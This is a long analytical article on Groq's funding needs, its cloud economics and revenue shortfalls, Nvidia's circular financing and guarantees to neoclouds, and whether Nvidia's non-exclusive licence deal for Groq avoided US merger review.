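A neocloud can lease its data centres, so that a landlord pays for construction and the neocloud pays rent. CoreWeave does this at Galaxy's Texas campus, where it has 526 megawatts under contract for its computers. Groq already leases space too. According to Sacra, it operates sites in Finland, Australia and the United Kingdom through Equinix, a large data-centre landlord. Companies can also lease chips, but they owe rent on both the buildings and the chips even when the machines are idle.

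Groq could borrow to buy its own chips. Lenders usually take the chips as security, but chips lose value quickly, so lenders also look for a customer who has signed a long contract and can afford to honour it. GroqCloud's pay-as-you-go developers can leave at any time, so their spending is weak backing for a loan. That may be one reason Groq now emphasises "medium and larger sized clusters". At an assumed interest rate of 10%, borrowing $4.5 billion would cost $450 million a year in interest, several times Groq's recent annual revenue.

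A large customer can also pay in advance, as Saudi Arabia did when it committed $1.5 billion to Groq's cluster there, according to Sacra. Other customers, including telecommunications companies, have owned the machines and paid Groq a fee to run them. If Groq counts those machines in its 200 megawatts, it needs less capital than the table suggests.

Nvidia or Dell could let Groq pay for equipment after delivery. Nvidia has gone further for OpenAI by supporting part of the lease and power payments at a site. Groq has not announced any such arrangement.

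Selling more shares would be simpler, but it would greatly reduce the existing owners' stake. If Groq raised the whole $4.5 billion at the $8 billion pre-money valuation that Davis discussed with investors in November, new shareholders would own 36% of the company. At a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, they would own 56%.

Groq's last announcement related to capacity seems to have been on 24 August, when it said it would install LPX and Vera Rubin racks with Dell. It did not disclose the number of racks, the delivery date or the price. Groq does not appear to have announced a loan, a new site or a major cluster customer since then.

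### Revenue so far

Groq has missed its revenue targets by a wide margin. In the spring of 2025 it expected more than $2 billion for the year, but in July The Information reported that Groq had cut its forecast to $500 million. The Information's reporter Miles Kruppa discussed the projections in its *Groq's Revenue Woes, Waabi's Driverless Trucks, AI Healthcare & E-com Agent Wars* (2025). TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025) repeated both figures from a Korean newspaper's summary.

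Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* dated the higher forecast to around the time of the Saudi deal. Groq's chief operating officer responded that there might have been a misunderstanding. Insiders told reporters that much of the missing revenue would come in 2026, and Sacra's profile attributes the delay to a shortage of data-centre capacity.

| | Annual revenue |
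|---|---|
| 2024, Sacra's estimate | $90 million |
| 2025, first forecast | more than $2 billion |
| 2025, forecast in July | about $500 million |
| Around the Nvidia deal in December 2025 | about $100 million |

Groq's revenue was therefore about a twentieth of its first forecast and a fifth of its second. If Sacra's estimate for 2024 is right, revenue had barely grown since that year.

The cloud supplied less than half of that $100 million in revenue. The rest presumably came from selling LPU systems and running them for other companies. Investor documents cited by Sacra show more than $40 million of cloud revenue in 2025 against more than $64 million of cloud expenses, so Groq spent about $1.60 on its cloud for every dollar the cloud took in. Sacra doesn't specify whether those expenses include the cost of the chips. If they don't, the loss was larger.

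Groq's owners considered selling GroqCloud before they decided to expand it. Three weeks after the Nvidia deal, Bloomberg's *Groq Is Said to Reach Out to Potential Bidders for Cloud Unit* (2026) reported that Groq had approached AI model makers and chip companies about buying the business, which Groq considered worth more than $1 billion. No sale followed, though Groq may have turned down offers, and in June the existing investors put in $650 million.

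Groq has published almost nothing about its finances in 2026. Its two funding announcements give no revenue, profit or debt.

### What a megawatt can earn from tokens

A cloud's annual profit from each megawatt, before staff and other overheads, is roughly

price per token × tokens at full load × utilisation − cost of the machines

where utilisation is the share of the possible output that the cloud sells. The model gpt-oss-120b is a good test case because many companies host it and publish their prices.

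Customers send far more text than they receive. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, Groq's average price is

(8 × $0.15 + 1 × $0.60) ÷ 9 = $0.20 per million tokens

SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per dollar* gives costs for the same mix on Nvidia's B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin. It puts the full cost of owning and running a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company. The table below also assumes that each GPU needs two kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling. One megawatt therefore supports 500 GPUs, which together cost about $7.6 million a year.

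| Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens | Revenue per megawatt at full load | Utilisation that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 tokens/s | $0.013 | $117 million | 6.5% |
| 138 tokens/s | $0.019 | $80 million | 9.5% |
| 192 tokens/s | $0.027 | $56 million | 13.5% |

These large margins assume that a cloud sells its full output all year, which none does. Demand falls at night, and a provider that promises quick answers has to keep machines free for busy periods. The costs also leave out salaries, sales and free accounts, and Groq can't buy or borrow as cheaply as the largest clouds. Groq's service is also faster than anything in the table. If a B200 could reach 500 tokens a second, it would serve fewer people at once, which would raise the cost of each token. If the cost rose to $0.10 per million tokens, Groq would need to sell half its capacity just to pay for the machines.

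Starting from 20% utilisation at 192 tokens a second, a change in any of the inputs can remove the profit:

| One megawatt for a year | Revenue | Machine cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 20% utilisation | $11.2 million | $7.6 million | +$3.6 million |
| 10% utilisation | $5.6 million | $7.6 million | −$2.0 million |
| 40% utilisation | $22.4 million | $7.6 million | +$14.8 million |
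| Price falls to $0.13 | $7.3 million | $7.6 million | −$0.3 million |
| Machines cost 50% more | $11.2 million | $11.4 million | −$0.2 million |

Revenue is the product of price, throughput and utilisation, so a 10% change in any of them has the same effect. Utilisation matters most in practice because it can vary the most. Rival hosts' prices for this model are within about a third of Groq's, and throughput roughly doubles from the fastest to the slowest speed SemiAnalysis compared, but utilisation can range from almost nothing to more than half.

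Groq's traffic figures suggest that finding enough demand will be hard. Groq says it processes "trillions" of tokens a week. Five trillion tokens a week, all sold at the average price of $0.20 per million, would bring in $52 million a year, close to the reported cloud revenue for 2025. Ten trillion would bring in about $104 million. These estimates are rough because Groq's mix of models and discounts is unknown, but they don't suggest that annual token sales have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

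One megawatt of B200s at full load could process 5.4 trillion tokens a week at 192 tokens a second. Even if idle time, faster service and larger models meant that Groq's real traffic needed ten times as much hardware, it would fit in about 10 megawatts. Groq already has 54 megawatts, so expanding to 200 makes sense only if it expects a very large increase in token sales or plans to rent out most of the new capacity as clusters.

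### The cluster business and CoreWeave's example

CoreWeave is a much larger example of the rental business. Its figures here are from late 2025 and probably understate its current size.

| | Groq | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Power in use | 54 MW in August 2026 | more than 850 MW expected at the end of 2025 |
| Power under contract | not disclosed | 2.9 GW |
| Revenue | about $100 million a year in late 2025 | $1.36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 |
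| Future revenue under contract | not disclosed | $55.6 billion |
| Profitability | cloud costs about 1.6 times cloud revenue in 2025 | operating margin of about 4% |

The revenue, power and contract figures for CoreWeave come from Particle.news' *CoreWeave Beats Q3 Revenue but Trims 2025 Outlook on Data-Center Delay*, which also gives a net loss of about $110 million for the quarter. The operating margin comes from Particle.news' *CoreWeave Shares Drop Nearly 30% After Cutting 2025 Revenue Outlook*.

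CoreWeave's contracts are the biggest difference between the two companies. OpenAI had committed $22.4 billion and Meta $14.2 billion, which gave lenders a reason to finance machines CoreWeave had not yet installed. Groq has named no customer of that size for its Nvidia clusters.

Even with those contracts, CoreWeave earned little. Its revenue was at least $6.4 million per megawatt a year, assuming its capacity during the quarter didn't exceed the 850 megawatts it expected at year-end. At the same rate, 200 megawatts would bring Groq about $1.3 billion a year, and a 4% operating margin would leave $51 million before interest. Groq could owe $450 million of interest if it borrowed to fill its gap. CoreWeave spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in over 12 months, largely because it was still growing. Newer machines should earn more per megawatt, but they also cost more.

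At 500 GPUs per megawatt, raising the rental price by just 50 cents per GPU-hour would add $2.2 million in revenue a year for each megawatt, or about $320 million across 146 megawatts if they were always rented. The length and price of Groq's contracts therefore matter more than how quickly it installs the equipment.

Delays are also expensive. Reuters' *CoreWeave flags hit from data center delay, shares fall* (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside data-centre company fell behind schedule. CoreWeave's customer agreed to wait, and the contract kept its full value. Groq also depends on outside landlords, and it may be less able to absorb a delay because it would still have to pay any loan or lease on idle chips.

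### Can Groq charge more for speed?

Groq would have better margins than a company that simply rents out GPUs if customers paid extra for fast answers. Coding agents are the best evidence that some will. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* reports that revenue from Cerebras's cloud doubled to $152 million in 2025 and that coding agents drove its recent growth. OpenAI uses Cerebras's chips for a version of its Codex coding assistant that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. So there is demand for speed, but Cerebras's cloud earned almost four times as much from it as Groq's did.

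Groq charges more than some other hosts for the same model, but it isn't clear that its speed is the reason. For the 8-to-1 mix on gpt-oss-120b, the prices on LLM Stats average $0.20 per million tokens at Groq, $0.14 at Novita and OpenAI, and $0.13 at DeepInfra. Fireworks charges the same as Groq, but LLM Stats lists its response delay as 5.8 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for Groq. In 2024, when Groq offered Mixtral at $0.27 per million tokens, SemiAnalysis asked whether Groq was subsidising its prices to attract attention.

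Prices for a given model also tend to fall. Groq charged $0.75 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and now charges $0.60, 20% less. The Next Web warned in June that price cuts by model makers such as DeepSeek would make it harder for Groq to compete. A host can partly offset falling prices by offering newer models, for which it can charge more. Groq charges four to five times as much for Qwen3.6-27B as for gpt-oss-120b, though part of the difference probably reflects higher running costs.

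The Nvidia equipment could help Groq most by letting it offer large open-weight models that would tie up too many of its old LPUs. With Vera Rubin and LPX racks, Groq could run these models at speeds that few others can match, and perhaps charge higher prices for them.

However, Nebius and other competitors can buy the same racks. Groq's experience with LPUs should help it avoid mistakes in the first months, but that advantage is likely to shrink as other clouds learn. Groq's management is also new. Sacra notes that Simon Edwards took over as chief executive after the Nvidia deal and left for the energy company Bloom Energy in April 2026, less than four months later.

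Groq also has little to stop customers from leaving. According to Sacra, a developer can move to Groq by changing three lines of code, and moving to a rival with a similar interface should be about as easy. Deutscher suggested that Groq could set itself apart by adding services such as managed databases, as CoreWeave has done. Such services make customers more likely to stay, but they would take engineers and money that Groq also needs for the 146 megawatts.

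## Why would Nvidia invest in its own customer?

Nvidia sells more machines when its customers have more money to spend, and as a shareholder it also profits if they succeed. Any investment in Groq would be too small to affect Nvidia's results, so the concern is about Nvidia's total exposure to other companies. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, and it has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations.

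Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who spend the money on the supplier's products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended such investments in November 2025, saying it was important that Nvidia's chips power all the top AI models (Fortune, 2025).

That reason fits Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic better than a stake in Groq, which runs other companies' models. Groq is probably useful to Nvidia as a neocloud. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Nvidia's biggest customers, but several also design their own AI chips. Neoclouds generally don't, so they have less bargaining power. Hyperscalers brought Nvidia $60.1 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The group that includes neoclouds brought in $47.5 billion, almost three times as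 much as a year earlier. Groq could also show other buyers that the LPX works in a commercial cloud.

### From Nvidia's investment to Nvidia's revenue

If Nvidia completes its investment, the money could return to it in four steps:

1. Nvidia pays Groq for new shares. It exchanges cash for an asset recorded at the same value, so it has no expense.
2. Groq orders LPX and Vera Rubin racks, presumably through Dell.
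3. Dell keeps part of the money for its own work and other suppliers, and pays Nvidia for the rest. Nvidia records that payment as revenue.
4. Groq rents out the machines or sells tokens from them. Its customers' payments are the first money in the chain that doesn't come from investors.

When an outside investor supplies the money, the last three steps are the same. The table compares the two cases for a $100 million investment, assuming all of it reaches Nvidia and Nvidia keeps its usual gross margin of about 75%. It leaves out tax and overheads.

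| | Outside investor pays | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Nvidia's cost of making the machines | $25 million | $25 million |
| Reported gross profit | $75 million | $75 million |
| Change in Nvidia's cash | +$75 million | −$25 million |
| Groq shares Nvidia holds, at cost | none | $100 million |

Nvidia reports the same revenue and gross profit either way, but in the second case it has in effect swapped machines that cost $25 million to make for $100 million of Groq shares. Nvidia does as well as it would from an ordinary sale if the shares hold their value, but loses $25 million if they become worthless, even though it reported a $75 million profit on the sale.

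The share price matters because, under US accounting rules, a supplier that pays a customer more than fair value for something generally has to treat the excess as a discount on its own sales. If Nvidia overpaid for Groq shares by $20 million, it should report $20 million less revenue. But auditors need to know what the shares are worth to apply this rule, and the best evidence of their value is a price agreed by an investor whose chief executive also chairs Groq.

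Nvidia's investment and Groq's order are both undisclosed, so nobody outside the two companies can trace the money yet. Tracing it would prove little anyway, because Groq could spend Nvidia's cash on rent and salaries and buy the machines with another investor's. The more important question is how much Groq would have ordered without Nvidia's money.

### When does financing inflate demand?

Nvidia's investment creates an order it wouldn't otherwise have if Groq couldn't have raised the same amount elsewhere on similar terms. Otherwise, Nvidia has merely taken another investor's place, and the investment adds nothing to its orders.

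Borrowing can multiply the effect. Suppose a neocloud can borrow $3 for every $1 its shareholders put in. An extra $100 million from Nvidia would let it buy $400 million of equipment, which Nvidia and its partners would count as ordinary sales. Comparing Nvidia's investments with its revenue can therefore understate how much demand the investments support.

A chip shortage weakens the case for investing in a customer to increase sales. Huang told analysts in August that Nvidia's "entire supply chain is challenged" (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a machine that goes to Groq is one that another customer doesn't get, so financing Groq mostly changes who gets the chips and leaves Nvidia's total revenue the same.

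This is a good reason to think that circular financing hasn't inflated Nvidia's past revenue by much. It is less reassuring about future revenue, because Nvidia also uses orders to plan production. In August it forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next financial year, based partly on customers' forecasts. If some of those customers can pay only while Nvidia and other investors keep funding them, Nvidia and its suppliers could build too much capacity and not find out until the shortage ends.

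The difference is in the fourth step. If Groq's customers pay enough to cover the cost of the machines, Nvidia's investment helped a useful business start earlier. If they don't, Groq needs money from new investors to keep ordering, and the earlier orders didn't reliably indicate lasting demand.

### How much support does Nvidia give?

Even if Nvidia supplied the whole $350 million, that would be less than 0.4% of the $96.2 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to July. At the lower estimate of $5.5 billion, the cost of all the equipment for Groq's expansion would be less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October.

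Nvidia's overall investment has grown quickly. In the year to January 2026 it spent $17.5 billion on private companies and funds, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). In the following nine months it spent $58.1 billion on listed and private shares. That was nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025 and almost as much as Nvidia spent buying back its own shares, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026).

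The table combines figures from Nvidia's November results with details from its July filing.

| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Already paid |
| Further share purchases promised, July | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027, subject to conditions |
| Commitments to neoclouds, October | $32 billion | If neoclouds can't sell the capacity to others |
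| Data-centre leases meant for other companies, July | $20 billion | If Nvidia can't pass the leases on |
| Guarantees, October | $118 billion | If tenants default |

These rows shouldn't be added up, because Nvidia has already spent the first amount and may never have to pay most of the last. The guarantees are mainly $105 billion for the Ohio site that OpenAI will use. These cover defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments over 20 years and end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. Nvidia wrote in its July filing that each generally takes effect when the lease begins, and it expects the first phase of the site in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.

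The smaller guarantees are closer to Groq's situation. As of July, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases, and the neoclouds had set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss. By October, its guarantees outside Ohio had grown to about $13 billion.

Nvidia's revenue for the nine months was about $294 billion, so its share purchases equaled about a fifth of its sales. Probably far less than a fifth of its sales depended on those purchases, because OpenAI and Anthropic also spend money on staff and other companies' chips, and Nvidia also invests in suppliers and financing firms. However, a customer that receives a small investment can borrow to place a large order. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from companies it has funded, which would settle the question.

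Nvidia can also help customers by letting them pay later. It normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it gives some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose by about 55% in the quarter to July, to $63 billion, while its revenue rose by 18%. Longer payment terms could explain the difference, but so could a large number of deliveries late in the quarter. Groq probably wouldn't qualify for the longer terms because it is private and loss-making.

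### Partner status and access to chips

The Nvidia Cloud Partner scheme, which Groq joined in August, is for companies that rent out computing on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia publishes detailed designs for connecting its servers, networks and storage, and gives partners who follow them a "Reference Platform" label. Partners also get technical and marketing help. They don't need Nvidia as a shareholder, and they still have to pay for their machines.

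During a shortage, early delivery can be worth more than a discount, and critics suspect that Nvidia delivers sooner to companies it has invested in. The evidence for this is thin. Nvidia owns shares in two of the first five clouds to receive Vera Rubin racks, CoreWeave and Nebius, but their size and experience might have put them near the front anyway. The other three, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are among the world's largest buyers of computing equipment. A fair test would compare similar clouds that ordered at the same time, with and without Nvidia's investment, but Nvidia doesn't publish its delivery queue.

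The evidence that Nvidia's support affects which chips a customer uses is much better. In exchange for Nvidia's guarantees, the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Groq hasn't announced a similar condition, though its plans already depend on Nvidia's racks.

### The critics and Nvidia's defence

James Kisner of the research firm Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies will lose value. In the first half of its financial year, gains on shares made up about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax ($23.7 billion of $141 billion). In the next quarter, those gains shrank to $1.8 billion, including a $1 billion loss on private companies.

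Lenders also became more cautious after reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, in a note that Gerut quotes, wrote that the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt then rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the higher price implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year, which is still low but about double the risk implied by the earlier price.

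The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, is worried about the financial system as a whole. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. The Bank also found that AI investment has supported global growth and that recent market shocks have spread little.

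The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Companies often put such financing deals into separate legal entities and support them with leases and guarantees, so it is hard for outsiders to see who would have to pay if a deal failed. Nvidia's guarantees work similarly, but Nvidia publishes its maximum exposure.

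Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, answered the criticism in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she told analysts. "We see it differently." She argued that AI companies have more demand than they can serve and that only a lack of computing power limits their growth. She also said that independent lenders assess every neocloud deal, and that Nvidia's equipment can go to someone else if a customer changes its plans.

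The shortage supports her first argument, at least for now. The second is weaker than it sounds because lenders assess a deal after Nvidia has promised to cover part of it, so their approval partly reflects Nvidia's credit, not the customer's. Her last argument holds if one customer fails while others are still waiting for chips, but not if demand falls everywhere, because many neoclouds would then be trying to get rid of the same machines.

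Kress added that Nvidia isn't making loans. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost a lot of money when the customers failed. But owning shares is riskier than lending, because a failed company pays its lenders before its shareholders. In return for that risk, Nvidia can gain if the customer does well.

### Who bears the loss if demand disappoints?

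If Groq failed, its shareholders would lose money first. Disruptive and the other investors have put in up to $1 billion since June, and Nvidia would join them if it completes its purchase. As a shareholder, Nvidia could lose only what it had invested. It would keep the money from machines it had already sold but lose Groq's future orders. Any lenders would be next to lose money. They could seize and sell the chips, but probably at a low price, since demand for inference would be weak. Landlords would lose rent, and customers who had paid in advance might lose their deposits.

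Nvidia would be much more exposed under the arrangement it offers some other neoclouds. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which gives banks enough confidence to lend. In return it gets a share of the neocloud's rental revenue above that minimum. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever it finds a customer who will pay more.

In an invented example, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud at least $40 million a year in rent and takes 20% of any rent above that. If outside customers pay $90 million, Nvidia receives $10 million. If they pay only $10 million, Nvidia pays the other $30 million, although it can use the spare capacity for its own research. Kress told analysts that "we get paid twice" under this model, once for the hardware and once from the rent. Nvidia would have to make its own payments when demand was weak and its chip sales were falling.

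| How the customer gets its money | Who loses if demand is weak | What Nvidia can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors and lenders only | Those investors, then the lenders | Future orders |
| Nvidia buys shares, as planned at Groq | Shareholders, including Nvidia, then lenders | Its stake and future orders |
| Nvidia promises minimum payments | Shareholders and Nvidia, then lenders | The promised payments and future orders |
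| Nvidia guarantees a lease | Shareholders and Nvidia, then the landlord | The guaranteed rent and future orders |

Nvidia could absorb large losses of this kind. Its shares in other companies were worth about $99 billion in July. If they lost half their value, Nvidia would lose about $49 billion, less than the $65.3 billion in net income it reported for the quarter to October. But it couldn't sell them all quickly, because $36.9 billion of the listed shares were under short-term restrictions on selling.

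Nvidia's agreements with its suppliers are a bigger risk. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, more than three times its guarantees. It can cancel or change some of these agreements, but a broad fall in demand could leave it with far more memory and chips than it could sell. The fall would be worse if Nvidia had relied on orders from customers it was helping to fund. Its suppliers would suffer too, as would people who own Nvidia shares through pension and index funds.

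Kress's claim that Nvidia's risk is "limited" is therefore fair for its investment in Groq and probably for its share purchases as a whole. It is harder to accept for all of Nvidia's commitments together, because a fall in demand could cause losses on shares, guarantees and supplies at once.

### Raising money after the autumn falls

In late August, Nvidia's market value was more than $5 trillion. By 18 November it had fallen to $3.7 trillion, even though Nvidia had just reported record revenue. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week that month, though prices partly recovered.

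A fall in share prices makes a company's next funding round more expensive, but doesn't take away cash it has already raised. If Groq raised $1 billion at the $8 billion valuation its chairman has discussed, new investors would own 11% of the company. At a valuation 25% lower, in line with the fall in Nvidia's shares, they would own 14%. Groq agreed the price of its August round before the falls, so that price isn't evidence of what investors would pay now.

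Borrowing is becoming more expensive too. The Bank of England reported that bond yields have risen, and it thinks heavy AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If Groq borrowed the $4.5 billion it seems to need, each extra percentage point of interest would cost $45 million a year, about as much as its cloud earned in 2025. It would also compete for lenders with hyperscalers, which have far more revenue and can offer much safer bonds. The Bank expects the industry to need even more financing in 2027.

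Companies with Nvidia's backing may find it easier to raise money in these conditions, because a guarantee from Nvidia reassures lenders who wouldn't trust a neocloud alone. But circular financing is most likely to inflate demand when outside investors pull back and Nvidia replaces them, because more of Nvidia's sales then depend on its own money.

In August, Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other firms to raise over $500 billion from third parties for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. The plan would make customers less dependent on Nvidia's cash, unless Nvidia has to guarantee the investors against losses.

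Nvidia may also become more selective. In November, Kress told analysts that deciding which customers' data centres to support takes "a lot of work", and that Nvidia looks closely at a company's strength and plans. She called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority" and also wants to help suppliers expand. Kisner expects her to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism". A small neocloud without large customer contracts could find it harder to get Nvidia's support than a year ago.

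## Did the licence avoid merger review, and did competition suffer?

Nvidia did not submit the Groq deal for merger review, and under the usual reading of US law it probably didn't have to. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose a licence to avoid review. The deal removed an independent chip designer from the market, but the company was very small, and large buyers of fast inference still have other suppliers.

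### Which purchases companies must report

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions before completing them. They must then wait, normally for 30 days, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). Officials who object can ask a court to stop the purchase while the companies are still separate. Restoring competition is much harder once the companies have combined their staff and products.

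Nvidia and Groq did not file for merger review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*, which cites Bloomberg. Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026) notes that, at the time, an acquisition worth more than $505.8 million had to be reported regardless of the buyer's and seller's size. Nvidia agreed to pay more than 30 times that. The filing fee, which has been $2.46 million for the largest deals since February 2026, is too small to be a deterrent.

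The delay a review causes is a much better reason to avoid one. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020 and gave up in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued to block the purchase. Nvidia closed the Groq deal within about a month of announcing it.

The HSR Act covers only purchases of voting shares, assets, and controlling stakes in entities that aren't corporations. Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, so its duty to file depends on whether it bought assets. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has pointed to the same test and asked when hiring a company's team amounts to buying its assets or stock.

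### Exclusive and non-exclusive licences

Patents and exclusive patent licences are both assets under the Act. In a rule on drug patents published in the Federal Register (2013), the FTC explained that an exclusive licence has the same effect as a sale because it shuts out everyone else, including the patent's owner. The rule applies only to the pharmaceutical industry, which accounted for all 66 exclusive patent licences that companies had reported in the previous five years. The FTC said exclusive licences in other industries could also be reportable.

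FTC staff treat non-exclusive licences differently, because the owner can keep using the patent. They do not consider granting one to be the acquisition of an asset. An old FTC interpretation letter describes a company that was buying the rights to an anxiety drug for $15.12 million, just above the $15 million threshold of the time. The company valued the non-exclusive patent licences in the package at $0.5 million to $2.25 million and subtracted that from the price, which brought the rest below the threshold. The staff agreed with this approach.

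The same method could reduce the reportable value of the $17 billion Groq deal to zero. Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq employees, and a company doesn't own its employees, so it can't sell them as assets.

FTC staff also define "non-exclusive" broadly. In another interpretation, they considered a licence non-exclusive when the technology's owner had kept the legal right to use it, but had no plans to do so and had promised not to license it to anyone else. Groq's licence could therefore qualify even if Groq has no plans to make LPUs again. The word "non-exclusive" in Groq's announcement also doesn't prove that Groq may license the design to a competitor such as AMD. The agreement would settle that, but it isn't public.

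These are staff interpretations that don't bind the FTC, and they don't rule out a case against Nvidia. In the anxiety-drug deal, the buyer counted exclusive know-how and customer data as assets. If Groq gave Nvidia designs or technical knowledge that Groq can no longer use, those might count as assets too. Investigators could also cite the goodwill in Nvidia's accounts, although merger law doesn't use the accounting definition of a business.

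### The rule against avoidance

Under 16 CFR 801.90, officials disregard any "device" that companies use for the purpose of avoiding their duty to file under the HSR Act. They apply the Act to the substance of the transaction instead.

LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance* reproduces the regulation with its two official examples. In one, the owner of twenty hardware stores agrees to sell them all to the same buyer through five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and the sales are completed on five successive days. Each sale is too small to report. But because the apparent purpose of the split is to avoid filing, the regulation treats the contracts as a single $60 million sale, which the companies must report.

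The Groq deal is harder to fit into this rule. Nobody doubts that the hardware buyer acquired shares, and the only issue is whether to add the five purchases together. Investigators would have to prove that Nvidia chose a licence to avoid filing and that it had, in substance, bought reportable assets. Nvidia could give other reasons for the structure, such as not wanting Groq's cloud business or saving tax. The best evidence of its motives is probably in emails and board papers that outsiders can't see.

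The regulation would require a filing if Nvidia in substance bought a chip-design business, with its technology and team, but not if it only took a licence and made some job offers, whatever its motives.

A purchase of assets can be reportable even if the seller stays independent, so transfer of control isn't quite the test for this part of the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* relies on that test when it suggests that regulators may struggle because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company.

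### The Justice Department's investigation

The Justice Department opened an investigation shortly after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The New York Times first reported the investigation on 9 September, citing two people familiar with the matter. It reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Neither the department nor Nvidia appears to have announced an outcome since.

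A fine for failing to file would hardly affect Nvidia. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 a day, which adds up to about $18 million from 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026, or 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq. A finding against Nvidia would matter more as a precedent, because other companies would then have to report similar deals and wait for approval.

Undoing the deal would be very difficult. Most of Groq's staff were leaving for Nvidia, and a court that cancelled the licence couldn't make engineers return. Groq was also to pay out much of the money.

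A deal can also be illegal even if the companies didn't have to report it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq distinguish between using these deals to evade filing and using them to buy up young competitors. US authorities can challenge an acquisition that harms competition at any time. If a court decided that Nvidia had acquired nothing, the authorities could still use the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade and attempts to monopolise a market. They would need evidence of harm to competition, which a filing case doesn't require.

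### How regulators treated similar deals

The Groq deal is much larger than most earlier reverse acqui-hires but has a similar structure. The details of the older deals come mostly from a letter that three Democratic senators sent to the two US agencies in February (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

| Deal | What the buyer got | Reported price | Known US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Use of its AI models, most of the staff | $650 million | FTC investigation |
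| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Licence, co-founders | not given | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Licence, co-founders | not given | Justice Department investigation |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Non-exclusive licence, two co-founders, research team | $2.4 billion | none reported |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Licence, chief executive | more than $900 million | none reported |
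| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Non-exclusive licence, founder, most of the staff | $17 billion | Justice Department investigation |
| Nvidia and Poolside | Licence to its "model factory", 109 staff | $6 billion | none reported |

None of these US inquiries appears to have led to a lawsuit or a fine. Nvidia's closest precedent is its Enfabrica deal, but Enfabrica made systems for connecting AI chips, whereas Groq made chips that competed with Nvidia's. The Next Web, which reported the Poolside figures, argues that a repeated pattern may matter more to regulators than any single deal. Such a pattern would at least make it harder for Nvidia to present each licence as a one-off.

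The companies left behind have often done badly. Writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, Alexandros Kazimirov calls these deals "quasi-mergers" because the start-up survives without most of its team. He writes that only Character.AI has stayed afloat, while Inflection and Adept have not. The coding company Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf in the same month as Google's deal. After its deal with Meta, Scale AI lost Google, its largest customer, and cut 200 jobs. Groq has done better than most by raising $1 billion, though for a different business.

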